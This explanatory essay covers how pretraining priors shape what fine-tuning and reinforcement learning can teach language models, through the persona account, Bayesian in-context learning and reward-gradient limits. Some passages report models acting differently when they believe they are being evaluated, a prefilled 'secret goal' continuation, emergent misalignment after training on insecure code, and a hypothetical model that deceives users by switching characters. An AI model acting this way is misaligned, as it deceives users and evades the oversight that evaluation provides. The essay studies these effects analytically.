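# Why language models pick up some dispositions from a few examples and resist training on others

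## What pretraining leaves in a model and what fine-tuning changes

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, got a language model to act as a helpful assistant by placing fourteen sample conversations before the user's request, without changing the model. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee removed the 10% of a model's training examples most closely linked to the phrase "your feelings are valid" and trained the model again on the rest. It used the phrase as often as before.

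A model can change its behavior broadly without any training, yet keep a single verbal habit after the most obvious source of that habit is removed. Much of the difference seems to depend on what the model was already likely to do before anyone tried to change it, which comes mostly from pretraining, the earliest and longest part of its training.

### The stages of training

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Pretraining runs the model over an enormous collection of documents and adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This lowers the log loss, −log p(next token), averaged over all positions in the text. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give the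 example of a document that contains the question "What is 347 × 28?" and the start of a worked solution. Predicting the rest of that document requires long multiplication. Predicting a story about two colleagues competing for the same job requires some model of what each of them wants.

A model at this point is a base model, which continues documents and has no particular habit of answering questions. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base model Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and some calendar facts about 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training as an assistant, also names Bush, but then gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

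Many developers now add midtraining, a late stage of text prediction on selected material such as mathematics, code and documents in question-and-answer form. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining and posttraining, typically shorter than the first and longer than the second. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining and 100 billion of midtraining for the Allen Institute for AI's model family of the same name, whose training data is public. The developers included instructions and written-out reasoning in the midtraining data to prepare the model for later training. A base model of this kind has therefore already been trained on a good deal of assistant-like text, which matters for any experiment that treats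 it as a clean starting point.

Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model, and post-training is all the fine-tuning that turns a base model into an assistant. Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, which still trains the model to predict the next token, but on demonstrations. Each demonstration is a request, such as "How do I boil an egg?", followed by a good reply. The smaller of the two Olmo 3 models that write out their reasoning was trained on 2.27 million demonstrations. About two-thirds of them were mathematics or code, and 290 were prompts about the model's own identity.

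Preference training teaches a model from comparisons between replies. For example, if a user is panicking about a presentation tomorrow, the training data might mark a warm, practical reply as better than a brusque one. The older method trains a separate reward model to predict these choices, then trains the language model to write replies that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) instead trains the language model on the pairs themselves. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues built 200,000 pairs by taking the preferred reply from a large model and the rejected one from a much smaller model. By that stage, training Olmo to imitate more of the large model's replies made it worse, but training it on the contrast between preferred and rejected replies still improved it.

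In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, something scores them, and training makes the tokens in high-scoring answers more likely. For a mathematics problem, the score can depend only on whether the final result is correct. Olmo 3's dataset for this stage had roughly 100,000 prompts on mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat.

These numbers make the effect of post-training look small. Lambert describes a similar view, that post-training is mainly elicitation, meaning it gets the model to do routinely what the base model could already do. But he thinks this view holds best for light post-training recipes. Post-training used only about 5% of the total compute for DeepSeek R1, a model known for its reasoning, and the scale of post-training has grown a great deal since R1's release.

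### Low-rank adapters

Experimenters often cannot afford to retrain every weight. Low-rank adaptation, the method that *LoRA* (2021) introduced, freezes each original weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product is added to it:

W′ = W + (α/r) · BA

Here r is the rank (the width of the thin matrices), and α scales the change. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-8 adapter for it holds 65,536, or 0.4% as many.

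How far LoRA results carry over to ordinary fine-tuning depends on what is measured. The AI company Thinking Machines found in *LoRA Without Regret* that, measured by log loss in supervised training, LoRA matches full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets and falls behind once the data exceeds what the adapter can hold. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) examined a side effect of training in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They fine-tuned a chat model on number sequences from a second model instructed to love a certain animal, and the first model began to name that animal as its favourite. The effect was strongest at a middle LoRA rank that varied by animal, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. Evidently, two methods can fit the training data equally well and still produce different habits. The same caution applies to the "your feelings are valid" result, because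 Rosser and Lee used a rank-64 adapter and a 1% sample of the Olmo 3 demonstrations.

### Dispositions and the pretraining prior

A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way across many situations. The ability to rhyme, for example, is a capability, which nearly every current model has. Knowing that Keats wrote odes is factual knowledge. A single rhymed reply to an odd question is a one-off response, which may never recur. A model has a disposition to rhyme if it rhymes without being asked, whether the question is about tax, cooking or bus timetables.

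The capability can be present for years without the disposition, and so the useful question about a model is often how probable a behaviour is rather than whether it is possible. Write x for a prompt, b for a kind of behaviour (the set of all replies that would count as an instance of it) and P₀ for the probabilities of the model before fine-tuning. Then

P₀(b | x) = the sum of P₀(y | x) over every reply y in b.

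The pretraining prior is the probability of each possible behaviour from a pretrained model, given a prompt. The term comes from Bayesian statistics, where a prior is the probability of something before new evidence arrives. The strength of a disposition is the probability of the corresponding behaviour, averaged over many different prompts.

There are too many possible replies to add up all their probabilities, but sampling gives an estimate of the prior. In an invented example, a base model gets the prompt "She told him she was panicking about tomorrow's presentation. He replied:" and produces 200 continuations. He gives practical advice in 90 of them, reassures her in 50, and tells her to pull herself together in 12, while the other 48 go on to something else. The estimated prior for brusqueness on this prompt is 6%, with a standard error of √(0.06 × 0.94 / 200), or about 1.7 percentage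 points. The prior depends on both the model and the prompt, so the share would probably be higher if the story had opened in an army barracks.

If no continuation had been brusque, we could conclude only, with 95% confidence, that the rate was below about 1.5% (three divided by the number of samples). That result would be consistent with a rate of 1% or one in a billion, though these may be very different starting points for training.

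Nief and colleagues made this kind of measurement with 50 prompts and 100 answers to each. Before any number training, the word "wolf" appeared in 8.9% of the answers. But their model had already been post-trained, so the 8.9% reflects both pretraining and post-training. Measuring the pretraining prior alone requires the base model.

### Cost, reach and persistence

The training requirement is the number of examples, tokens or updates needed to bring a disposition from its starting rate to a chosen rate. Reach is how far the change carries over to prompts unlike those in the training data. Persistence is how much of the change remains after later training.

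How easily a model learns a disposition, how widely it applies it, and how long it keeps it don't necessarily go together. A disposition can take few examples to learn and be easily lost. Suppose fifty demonstrations are enough to make a model end every reply with "fair winds", and training on two hundred ordinary conversations then removes the habit. Another disposition can take many examples to learn and then last. Suppose a developer needs 100,000 examples before a model reliably asks what an ambiguous request means, and the model still asks after training on a million further examples of programming. Neither case tells us how widely the disposition applies. The model might say "fair winds" in every language and on every subject even though the fifty demonstrations were all about cookery, and it might ask about ambiguous requests only when booking travel.

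In the wolf experiment, how strongly the trained trait appeared depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. Nief and colleagues trained with a one-line system prompt that stated the model's name and maker and had nothing to do with animals. At the best rank for this setup, "wolf" appeared in 50.4% of answers under the same system prompt and in 12.9% when the system prompt was empty.

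The simplest way to test whether a tendency persists is to measure it after each stage of training. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) does this for Olmo 3, scoring how well the model separates coherent descriptions of a method from incoherent ones, and real statistics from fabricated ones. The score for method descriptions fell from 0.44 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.39 after preference training, then rose to 0.61 after the last round of reinforcement learning. The score for statistics went from 0.02 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.06 after the last round. The model was therefore almost as susceptible to made-up numbers after one stage of preference training and two of reinforcement learning as it had been before them.

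These results are limited evidence about dispositions. The measurements begin after supervised fine-tuning, so they cannot show whether the weakness came from pretraining or from the fine-tuning demonstrations. The later stages targeted general skills such as mathematics and coding, so the weakness's persistence is less evidence of resistance to training than it would be if those stages had tried to remove it. The weakness may not be a disposition if the model cannot tell that a statistic is invented.

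### Measuring a disposition

The most common method is to sample replies and have a second model, the judge, score them against a written standard. Rosser and Lee wrote 100 questions for each behaviour they studied and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the answers. On their scale for validating feelings, +5 meant an explicit "your feelings are valid" or similar, and −5 meant a reply that dealt only with the substance of the problem. The advantage of this method is that it scores what a user would see.

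A score can change for reasons unrelated to the trait. The midtrained Olmo 3 model often strayed from the question, and the judge marked it down for that until Rosser and Lee rewrote the judge's instructions. Even then, only 14.5% of its replies counted as usable answers from an assistant, compared with 98% for the published model after supervised fine-tuning. If the fine-tuned model validates feelings more often than the midtrained one, fine-tuning may have taught it to do so, or may only have taught it to stay in the conversation long enough for an existing tendency to show.

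Formatting causes similar trouble. Lambert warns that a prompt's layout can lower a model's score on a test from 60% to nearly zero. Counting a word removes the need for a judge but introduces other errors. For example, the reply "anything but a wolf" counts as a "wolf" answer.

The other method needs no sampling and no judge. The experimenter fixes a prompt x and two replies, a and b, and computes

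Δ = log P(a | x) − log P(b | x).

A positive Δ means that the model gives a the higher probability. Repeated measurements give the same value, apart from tiny numerical differences. Δ suits base models, which can assign a probability to a well-formed answer even when they rarely produce one. It also detects changes that sampling can miss. If training raises a reply's probability from one in ten million to one in ten thousand while the alternative's probability stays the same, Δ grows by 6.9 (in natural logarithms), yet the reply would more likely than not be absent from 5,000 samples.

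The same example shows how Δ can mislead. Δ is a ratio, so it doesn't measure how often either reply would occur. A model may assign a kind answer a thousand times the probability of a cruel one and still give neither, because nearly all its probability lies on some other reply. Preference training can widen the gap just by making the rejected reply rarer, without making the preferred one more common. Length also affects Δ, because the probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a longer reply tends to score lower whatever its content. Two fixed sentences are also a narrow sample of a behaviour. If a model shifted from "your feelings are valid" to "it makes sense that you feel this way", Δ would fall even though only the phrasing of the disposition had changed.

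A compromise is to fix the beginning of a reply and sample the rest. Rosser and Lee cut off the fine-tuned Olmo 3 model's answers just before the behaviour appeared, and had both that model and the midtrained one continue from there. This avoids the problem of wandering, since the midtrained model starts in the middle of a competent answer. But the fine-tuned model wrote the opening, so a high rate of the behaviour shows that it tends to follow such openings, not how often the midtrained model would write one itself.

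## Training examples as evidence about a character

To predict how much training a behaviour needs, we have to know how probable it is after pretraining and how far each example shifts that probability. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic addressed this in February 2026 with the persona selection model. On their account, a training example is evidence about the character who would produce it, and a model trained on several examples can infer roughly how that character would behave in a new case.

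### The steps of the account

A persona is a character that a language model can simulate. Pretraining text comes from a vast number of people and describes many more, along with fictional characters and machines, and a model lowers its loss by predicting what each of them would say or do next. The account therefore assumes that pretraining teaches a model many characters, each with some probability. When such a model continues a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", the Assistant could be any of many characters, some helpful, some rude and some manipulative. Marks and colleagues credit this idea to earlier writers, including Andreas and the pseudonymous janus, who both published versions of it in 2022.

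Fine-tuning then shifts probability between the characters. If a developer trains the model to answer x with y, the characters who would have given that answer become more likely, and the others less likely. The model still has a distribution over characters after training, so chance and the wording of the prompt still affect which version of the Assistant a user gets.

The last step is that traits tend to occur together. Examples of a brusque Assistant are also evidence about whether the Assistant is patient, vain or cruel, even if none of them touches on those traits. Write c for a character, t for a trait and D for the training examples. Then

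P(t | D) = the sum of P(t | c) · P(c | D) over every character c.

In a hypothetical example, a model starts with three candidate characters for the Assistant: a patient helper (90% probability), a busy expert (9%) and a bully (1%). They would reply brusquely to a panicking user 5%, 40% and 80% of the time, respectively. After training on three such replies, the probabilities become 1% for the helper, 52% for the expert and 47% for the bully. If only the bully insults people, and does so in half its conversations, the rate of insults rises from 0.5% to 23%, even though no training example contained an insult. A developer who only wanted short answers could reduce this risk by choosing brusque replies that also solve the user's problem, because the bully would rarely write those.

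Some evidence that the Assistant draws on characters from pretraining comes from behaviour that nobody had a reason to train. Marks and colleagues started a reply for Claude Opus 4 with the beginning of a private thought about not revealing "my secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips". This goal is a stock example in writing about dangerous AI, and they find it extremely implausible that post-training would have rewarded this continuation. Because the opening words required a secret goal, the result is evidence of where the model got one, but it doesn't show that the Assistant has such a goal at other times.

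Another of their examples is weaker. Asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies", which they take as a sign that the model is simulating a human. But popular writing on biology often uses "our" this way, and a model could pick up the phrasing without simulating anyone in particular.

Assistants also make mistakes that no human character would make. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that it does, answered no, and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues reply that an author with limited skill can write a character badly. Their best guess is that the model was trying to combine two incompatible facts about the Assistant, that it knows arithmetic and that it says no to simple yes-or-no questions about sums. Limited skill is a reasonable explanation for a model that miscounts letters, but accepting it also removes many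 of the cases that might have counted against the account.

### How many examples a character needs

The idea of examples as evidence has a standard mathematical form. Take a character c and a rival c′. By Bayes' rule,

ln [P(c | D) / P(c′ | D)] = ln [P(c) / P(c′)] + the sum over all examples of ln [P(y | x, c) / P(y | x, c′)].

The first term on the right is the logarithm of the prior odds. Each term in the sum is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the reply y would be from c than from c′. If the prior odds against c are A to 1 and every example has the same ratio R, then c draws level with its rival after about

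N = ln A / ln R

examples. Reaching 99% takes another ln 99 / ln R.

| Prior odds against the character | Likelihood ratio per example | Examples to reach even odds | Examples to reach 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 1 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| 1,000,000,000 to 1 | 4 | 15 | 18 |
| 1,000 to 1 | 1.1 | 72 | 121 |
| 1,000,000,000 to 1 | 1.1 | 217 | 266 |

If each example has a likelihood ratio of 4, making the character a million times less probable adds only ten examples to the number needed. Lowering the ratio from 4 to 1.1 multiplies that number by more than fourteen. The choice of examples can therefore matter more than a low prior. A character with odds of a billion to one against it needs far fewer examples, if they strongly favor it, than a thousand-to-one character whose examples favor it only weakly.

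A training example is strong evidence for a character if rival characters would be unlikely to write it. Nearly any two competent characters, whatever their temperaments, are about equally likely to write a correct long multiplication, so it does little to distinguish between them. Most of Olmo 3's demonstrations were mathematics or code, so they may have done less to determine the Assistant's character than one would expect from their number, though the tone of a worked solution is also some evidence.

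The prior in this formula applies to a character, whereas the pretraining prior defined earlier applies to a behaviour, and one doesn't determine the other. If a base model gives brusque replies 6% of the time, perhaps 6% of its characters are always brusque and the rest never are, or perhaps every character is brusque 6% of the time. Sampling from one prompt would give the same 6% either way. In the first case, a single brusque example rules out all the characters that are never brusque. In the second, the example has a ratio of 1, so it is no evidence about which character wrote it. Training could still make the model brusque in the second case, but it would have to change the characters, not just choose among them.

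### Evidence from prompting

Prompts are convenient for testing the formula because an experimenter can add examples one at a time without changing the model. Askell and colleagues' fourteen sample conversations were enough to make the model act as a helpful assistant, which fits the idea that a helpful character starts with a fairly high prior probability. But results from a prompt of one fixed length can't show how the probability grows with each example.

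Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived the whole curve. ("In-context learning" means picking up a task from examples in the prompt.) They wrote ρ⁺ for the prior of the task that the examples come from and P⁺ for the probability which that task gives to each of its own examples. With ρ⁻ and P⁻ for the alternatives, the probability of the next correct example after n examples is

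[ρ⁺(P⁺)^(Kn+1) + ρ⁻(P⁻)^(Kn+1)] / [ρ⁺(P⁺)^(Kn) + ρ⁻(P⁻)^(Kn)].

K is a fitted number for how much the model learns from each example. The n examples count as Kn examples, so the odds on the right task are (ρ⁺/ρ⁻) · (P⁺/P⁻)^(Kn). Taking logarithms gives the formula above.

The researchers first tested the law on small models they had trained from scratch on artificial text. The text came from five equally common hidden Markov models, random processes that produce strings of symbols. The priors they recovered from the trained models' behaviour were noisy but roughly equal, as they should have been. A source a thousand times rarer than the rest would have been a harder test. K tended to be higher when each example was longer and so carried more information.

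Arora and colleagues fitted four formulas to the first 5% of each curve and used them to predict the rest. The average error, as a fraction of the mean probability, was 0.049 for the Bayesian law, 0.062 for a power law, 0.081 for a logistic curve and 0.114 for a bounded power law. When fitted to the whole curve, all four did about equally well. The same was true for seven real chat models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, on tests of reasoning, personality and harmful requests. For those models, the average error was 0.163 for the Bayesian law and 0.160 for the logistic curve, which assumes nothing about evidence or priors. Arora and colleagues conclude that the models' behaviour is compatible with Bayesian learning, but they do not claim to have proved that the models learn this way.

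*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with five personas that a chat model does not normally adopt: a psychopath, a Machiavellian, a narcissist, a moral nihilist, and someone who believes that life has no meaning. For each persona, the experimenters asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct whether it would say each of 1,000 statements. The persona's answer was "yes" for half of the statements and "no" for the other half, so the model could not succeed by always agreeing. The prompt contained between 0 and 128 questions already answered in character, and the experimenters recorded the probability that the model would answer the next one in character too.

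They also steered the model, which means adding a vector to its internal activations while it runs. They made the vector by subtracting the average activations for one kind of answer from those for the opposite kind. Their formula for the log-odds of an answer in character is

a·m + b + γN^(1−α),

where m is the strength of the steering, N is the number of examples, b stands for the starting log-odds, and a, γ and α are fitted along with b. Examples add evidence, while steering shifts the starting point.

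Bigelow and colleagues fitted the formula at some steering strengths and used it to predict the results at others. The correlation between predicted and actual probabilities averaged 0.98 across the five personas. They could also predict how many examples it would take for the persona to become the more probable one, with a correlation of 0.97. Two other models of similar size gave similar results. Llama 3.1 70B followed the same formula but began to match the personas after only a few examples. The narcissist persona took more examples than the other four and responded less to weak steering. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that its statements may be a weaker signal, which here means a lower likelihood ratio.

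In the simple formula, the hundredth example adds as much as the first. The exponent 1 − α makes each further example add less. Bigelow and colleagues assumed this because earlier work had found that a model's loss on successive examples in a prompt falls as a power law. If α were 0.5, a figure chosen only for illustration, the 5, 15 and 217 examples in the table would become about 25, 220 and 47,000. The number needed would grow most when each example is weak evidence. Arora and colleagues got good fits with a constant K and no such discount, so the shape of the curve is not settled.

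These results support the arithmetic of priors and evidence better than they support the rest of the account. The examples and test questions came from the same set of statements, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model that answers like a narcissist also acquires a narcissist's other traits. The starting log-odds b came from the fit, not a separate measurement, and it describes chat models, whose post-training had already made some of these personas less likely. The formula describes averages over 100 random prompts, not single conversations. It fails under very strong steering, when the answers approach chance. In at least one small model, Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

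### Learning a character from a description

A description can be stronger evidence than an example. If a user writes in German and the Assistant replies in German, we learn very little about the Assistant, since nearly any character would do the same. The sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German" identifies the trait exactly. Berglund and colleagues (2023), cited by Marks and colleagues, trained a model on many paraphrases of that sentence. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although its training data had no demonstrations of this. In a similar experiment, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model on documents stating that it adds type hints (notes on what kind of data a piece of code handles) only when someone is evaluating it. The model then added them when it was told, or could work out, that it was being evaluated.

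Both of these models could already do what the descriptions called for. In *Programming by Backprop*, Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025) studied behaviour that a model had never had the chance to learn. They invented short Python functions with nonsense names, trained models on a function's code, and then asked for the function's output on a given number without showing the code again.

Training on the code alone did little. The method worked only after a preliminary stage in which the model was trained on the code of 100 other functions, with 30 worked examples of each. After that stage, Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters, got 37% of answers right on average when trained only on a new function's code. Training on a single function's code was then as effective as training on up to 100 worked examples. The comparison is fair because the models trained on worked examples went through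 the same preliminary stage, but it doesn't count the training done in that stage. All the models were still more accurate when the code was in the prompt.

The models learned the functions better from Python code than from an equivalent explanation in English, though the gap was smaller for larger models. The method worked well only when the experimenters varied the wording around the instructions. In another test, Cook and colleagues taught GPT-4o some new ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Worked examples that favoured certain shifts made the model better at those shifts than at others. Training on the cipher's code gave more even results across shifts, and training on code and examples together gave the best results.

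Berglund's and Cook's experiments didn't involve personality, but they suggest why describing a character might work better than describing an unfamiliar function. Novels and biographies describe someone as stingy and then show that person haggling over a bus fare, so pretraining may already contain something like the preliminary stage for human traits. If so, a description should work well for traits that text often names and illustrates, and badly for traits that have no common name or that few stories illustrate. Neither experiment tests this.

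### Where training departs from Bayes' rule

Fine-tuning makes many small changes to a model's weights by gradient descent and doesn't calculate a posterior. Someone who reads the same letter five times has no more evidence than after the first reading, but a model trained five times on the same example changes further each time. A higher learning rate gives every example a larger effect. The order of the evidence makes no difference under Bayes' rule, but a model can forget what it learned early in training.

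One fix is to multiply the evidence in the formula by a constant that depends on the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. The formula would then give the number of examples only up to that constant, but it would still predict that a character with a lower prior takes more examples to train than one with a higher prior, given equally telling examples and the same training settings.

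The revised explanation doesn't account for every result. The animal preferences that Nief and colleagues produced depended on which weights they trained, even though the evidence about the Assistant's character was the same each time.

Arora and colleagues have more direct evidence on whether fine-tuning only redistributes probability. Their small models had learned five sources of artificial text, and they fine-tuned these models on text from just one. Beyond a certain amount of training, the prior shifted abruptly to the favoured source, and larger models needed more training before this happened. Lighter fine-tuning mostly changed the priors. Heavier fine-tuning also made the models worse at predicting the other four sources, even when they were already reading text from them, so it had damaged what the models had learned about those sources. Preference training with DPO even made the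 models worse at predicting the source it was supposed to favour. Training thus seems most like choosing among existing characters when it is light supervised fine-tuning.

Models also learn behaviour that no character in the pretraining text has. Such behaviour has a prior of exactly zero, so by the formula no finite number of examples would be enough to teach it. Marks and colleagues give the example of the special syntax that Claude uses to call outside tools, which no earlier character could have known. They say that the model learns a new fact about the Assistant, namely that it knows this syntax. That may be right, but learning a new fact is different from choosing among characters, and the formula can't predict how much training it takes. Marks and colleagues consider the strict view, that fine-tuning is simply conditioning on evidence, somewhat too strong for the data.

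### Explaining results after the fact

The account's best-known success is explaining emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with security holes, begins to behave harmfully in unrelated conversations. A commenter under the post by Marks and colleagues argued that the account could have explained the opposite result equally well. Most insecure code comes from programmers who are careless and mean no harm. If the training had not changed the model's character, the commenter wrote, supporters of the account could have said that the model had correctly inferred a careless programmer.

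One of the post's authors replied that the code doesn't look careless. The author estimated that about a sixth of the examples insert an unrequested command that gives every user of a computer full access to a file. Another example passes insurance data from a web request to a Python function whose documentation warns in a large red box against using it on untrusted data. The author added that base rates affect how common malice is before training, while the account predicts only that malice becomes more common afterwards. The commenter still disagreed about the code, but granted that a related result was harder to explain both ways. In that experiment, a model trained to use archaic names for birds began to answer other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century.

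Suppose there are 1,000 careless programmers for every malicious one. If a malicious programmer is twice as likely to write a given flaw, ten examples make the two about equally likely, and in a large training set the base rate hardly matters. If both are equally likely to write it, the likelihood ratio is 1 and no number of examples will change the odds. The dispute is therefore about this ratio, and the relevant evidence is the author's details about the code.

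But with a ratio of 2 and a large training set, the same arithmetic would leave an exact Bayesian learner nearly certain that the Assistant was malicious. In practice, as the author says in the same exchange, broadly malicious behaviour remains quite rare in these models. Perhaps few of the examples distinguish malice from carelessness, or perhaps a malicious character rarely shows its malice. Training may also shift the model much less than Bayes' rule would.

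The commenter asked for surprising predictions made in advance, and researchers could estimate the ratio before any fine-tuning. For example, they could give a base model the start of a program, saying in one version that a malicious programmer wrote it and in another that a careless one did, and compare the probabilities of the flawed lines that follow. They could then use the account to predict which datasets would change a model's character and which would not. Marks and colleagues list stating and testing such predictions as work still to be done.

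### How much of a model's behaviour personas explain

Marks and colleagues are confident that personas are an important part of how current assistants behave, but much less sure that personas explain all of that behavior. In their hypothetical example, a model can simulate Alice, who is well informed up to 2025, and Bob, who knows nothing of events after 2020. Its developer trains it to answer questions well but to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn a version of Alice who lies, or it might learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. If it switches, the system deceives its users even though neither character is dishonest, and someone who studied only the characters would miss the problem.

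They also tested real models with a user's message in which a coin flip would decide between two tasks, one that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to prefer and one it tends to avoid. The text stopped just before the result. In one version, with the preferred task on heads, the model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The bias toward the preferred task appeared across 50 variants, half of which put that task on tails. The base model usually gave each side about 50%.

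The model was predicting the user's words, so post-training had changed more than how it wrote the Assistant's lines. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may carry over to other characters, but acknowledge that the result also fits a model with preferences of its own, separate from any character. Other observations are evidence against such separate preferences. Given "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, Claude Opus 4.6 continued the text as if it were part of a programmer's notebook file, much as a base model might.

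The account is weakest for long reinforcement learning. Programs that started from random weights have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level through reinforcement learning alone, without human games or characters to draw on. Enough of the same kind of training could presumably give a language model goals that don't belong to any persona. Marks and colleagues think the view of post-training as elicitation may become less accurate as post-training grows. However, the account did not seem to them to predict behaviour any less well during 2025, when post-training expanded a great deal. They did not measure this, and their impression covers models only up to the start of 2026.

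Another commenter expected reinforcement learning to distort the Assistant gradually until it no longer resembled any character in the pretraining text, with no sudden switch to a different character and no hidden agent behind the Assistant. If that is right, the probabilities of characters after pretraining would help predict the effects of the first few thousand fine-tuning examples much better than those of the last few million.

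## What a training update can and cannot reach

The second account of the pretraining prior is about optimisation and doesn't involve characters. Gradient descent moves each weight in the direction that most improves the training objective, and how far it moves them depends partly on what the model already does. A behaviour that is easy to teach by demonstration can therefore be nearly impossible to teach by reward.

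### Demonstrations and rewards

Suppose a model has only two possible behaviours on some prompt, the wanted one with probability p and another with probability 1 − p. The model computes a number z, called the logit, which here equals the log-odds ln[p/(1 − p)].

Training on a demonstration of the wanted behaviour raises ln p. The slope of ln p with respect to z is

d(ln p)/dz = 1 − p,

so a demonstration moves the logit in proportion to 1 − p. The push is strongest when the behaviour is rare.

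In reinforcement learning, the model has to produce the behaviour itself before anything can reward it. If the wanted behaviour earns 1 and the other earns 0, the expected reward is p, and its slope is

dp/dz = p(1 − p).

The extra factor of p appears because only a fraction p of the model's attempts earn the reward. Each of those attempts moves the logit as far as a demonstration would, and the rest don't move it.

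| Probability of the wanted behaviour | Push from a demonstration | Average push from a reward | Chance of at least one case in eight samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 99.6% |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 7.7% |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.8% |
| 0.000001 | 1 | 0.000001 | 0.0008% |

These differences add up over a training run. With a step size of 0.1, raising a behaviour from a probability of 0.001 to even odds takes about 80 demonstrations, or about 10,000 sampled replies when training on rewards. Starting from one in a million, it takes about 150 demonstrations or 10 million samples. The number of demonstrations needed grows with the logarithm of the prior odds against the behaviour, as in the log-odds formula for characters, while the number of samples grows in proportion to those odds.

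Developers usually sample a small group of replies to each prompt, so the last column of the table gives the chance that a behaviour appears at least once in eight replies, 1 − (1 − p)⁸. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular method, subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward and divides by the group's spread. One success among eight replies then counts seven times as much as each failure. But if all eight earn the same reward, the prompt has no effect. With eight replies per prompt, a run of 100,000 prompts, roughly the size of Olmo 3's dataset for this stage, would have a 45% chance of never producing a one-in-a-million behaviour.

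The same limit makes existing habits hard to train away. Suppose a model opens 99.9% of its replies with a compliment, and its developer rewards replies that don't. In more than 99% of groups of eight, every reply contains the compliment, so all eight receive the same reward and the model doesn't change. Penalising every compliment without comparing replies hardly helps, because each penalty moves the logit of a near-certain behaviour by only 0.001 of the step size. Training the model on a few dozen written replies without compliments would do much more.

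### Small gradients in practice

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a general version of this result. For any prompt, the size of the average gradient is at most the reward's standard deviation raised to the power 2/3, times a factor that depends on the network and the length of the reply. If nearly all of a model's replies earn the same reward, the gradient is close to zero, even if that reward is low.

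They then trained two small models, GPT-2 and T5-base, on seven text-generation tasks. In three of the tasks, the models' outputs for many prompts earned low rewards with almost no spread. One of these tasks gave the model a passage and a question, and the pretrained model often continued the passage instead of answering. On this task, the spread of a prompt's rewards before training correlated at 0.48 with how much reinforcement learning changed its average reward. For supervised training, the correlation was 0.05.

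Poor sampling could also explain that pattern, so Razin and colleagues built classification problems with few enough possible answers to compute the average gradient exactly. For some inputs, pretraining had made the correct answer very unlikely. Even with the exact gradient, models trained with reinforcement learning failed to learn those answers in a reasonable time, while models trained with supervision learned them quickly. More samples alone would therefore not have solved the problem.

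Higher learning rates, more random sampling and a bonus for variety didn't help on the question-answering task. Supervised training beforehand raised the final reward from 0.10 to 0.54. Using only 1% of the prompts and 40% of the usual steps for this training gave 96% of the reward that followed a full supervised stage. The models were small by current standards, and none of the rewards came from human preferences, so the exact percentages may not carry over to current assistants.

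*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) found a similar dependence in working habits, which are closer to dispositions. The researchers used identical reinforcement learning to train two base models of about the same size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target. Both started with low scores, but after 250 steps Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

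Before reinforcement learning, Qwen was already much more likely than Llama to check its results, abandon a failing approach, set intermediate goals and work backwards from the target. Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on worked puzzles that showed these habits, and after the same reinforcement learning Llama did as well as Qwen or better. Worked puzzles with wrong final answers were just as effective, so Llama had evidently lacked the habits, not the solutions. When the examples contained empty reasoning or meaningless filler of the same length, Llama reached only about 30 to 35% accuracy after reinforcement learning.

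They also got Llama to match Qwen without Countdown examples by continuing its pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical text, selected for the four habits and rewritten as questions, thoughts and answers. A control set in the same format, but with few signs of the habits, produced little improvement. This is good evidence that the starting probabilities caused the difference, at least for these two models and this game. The habits that reinforcement learning favoured also depended on the game. When Llama's examples showed all four, training strengthened checking and backtracking but weakened the other two.

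### Rewards with no information

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers instead raised it by 29.1 points. Random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models and made some of them worse.

Before this training, Qwen wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it had no way to run the code. Those answers were right 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the rest. With random rewards, the share of answers containing code rose above 90%. Making the model begin its answers with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points without any training.

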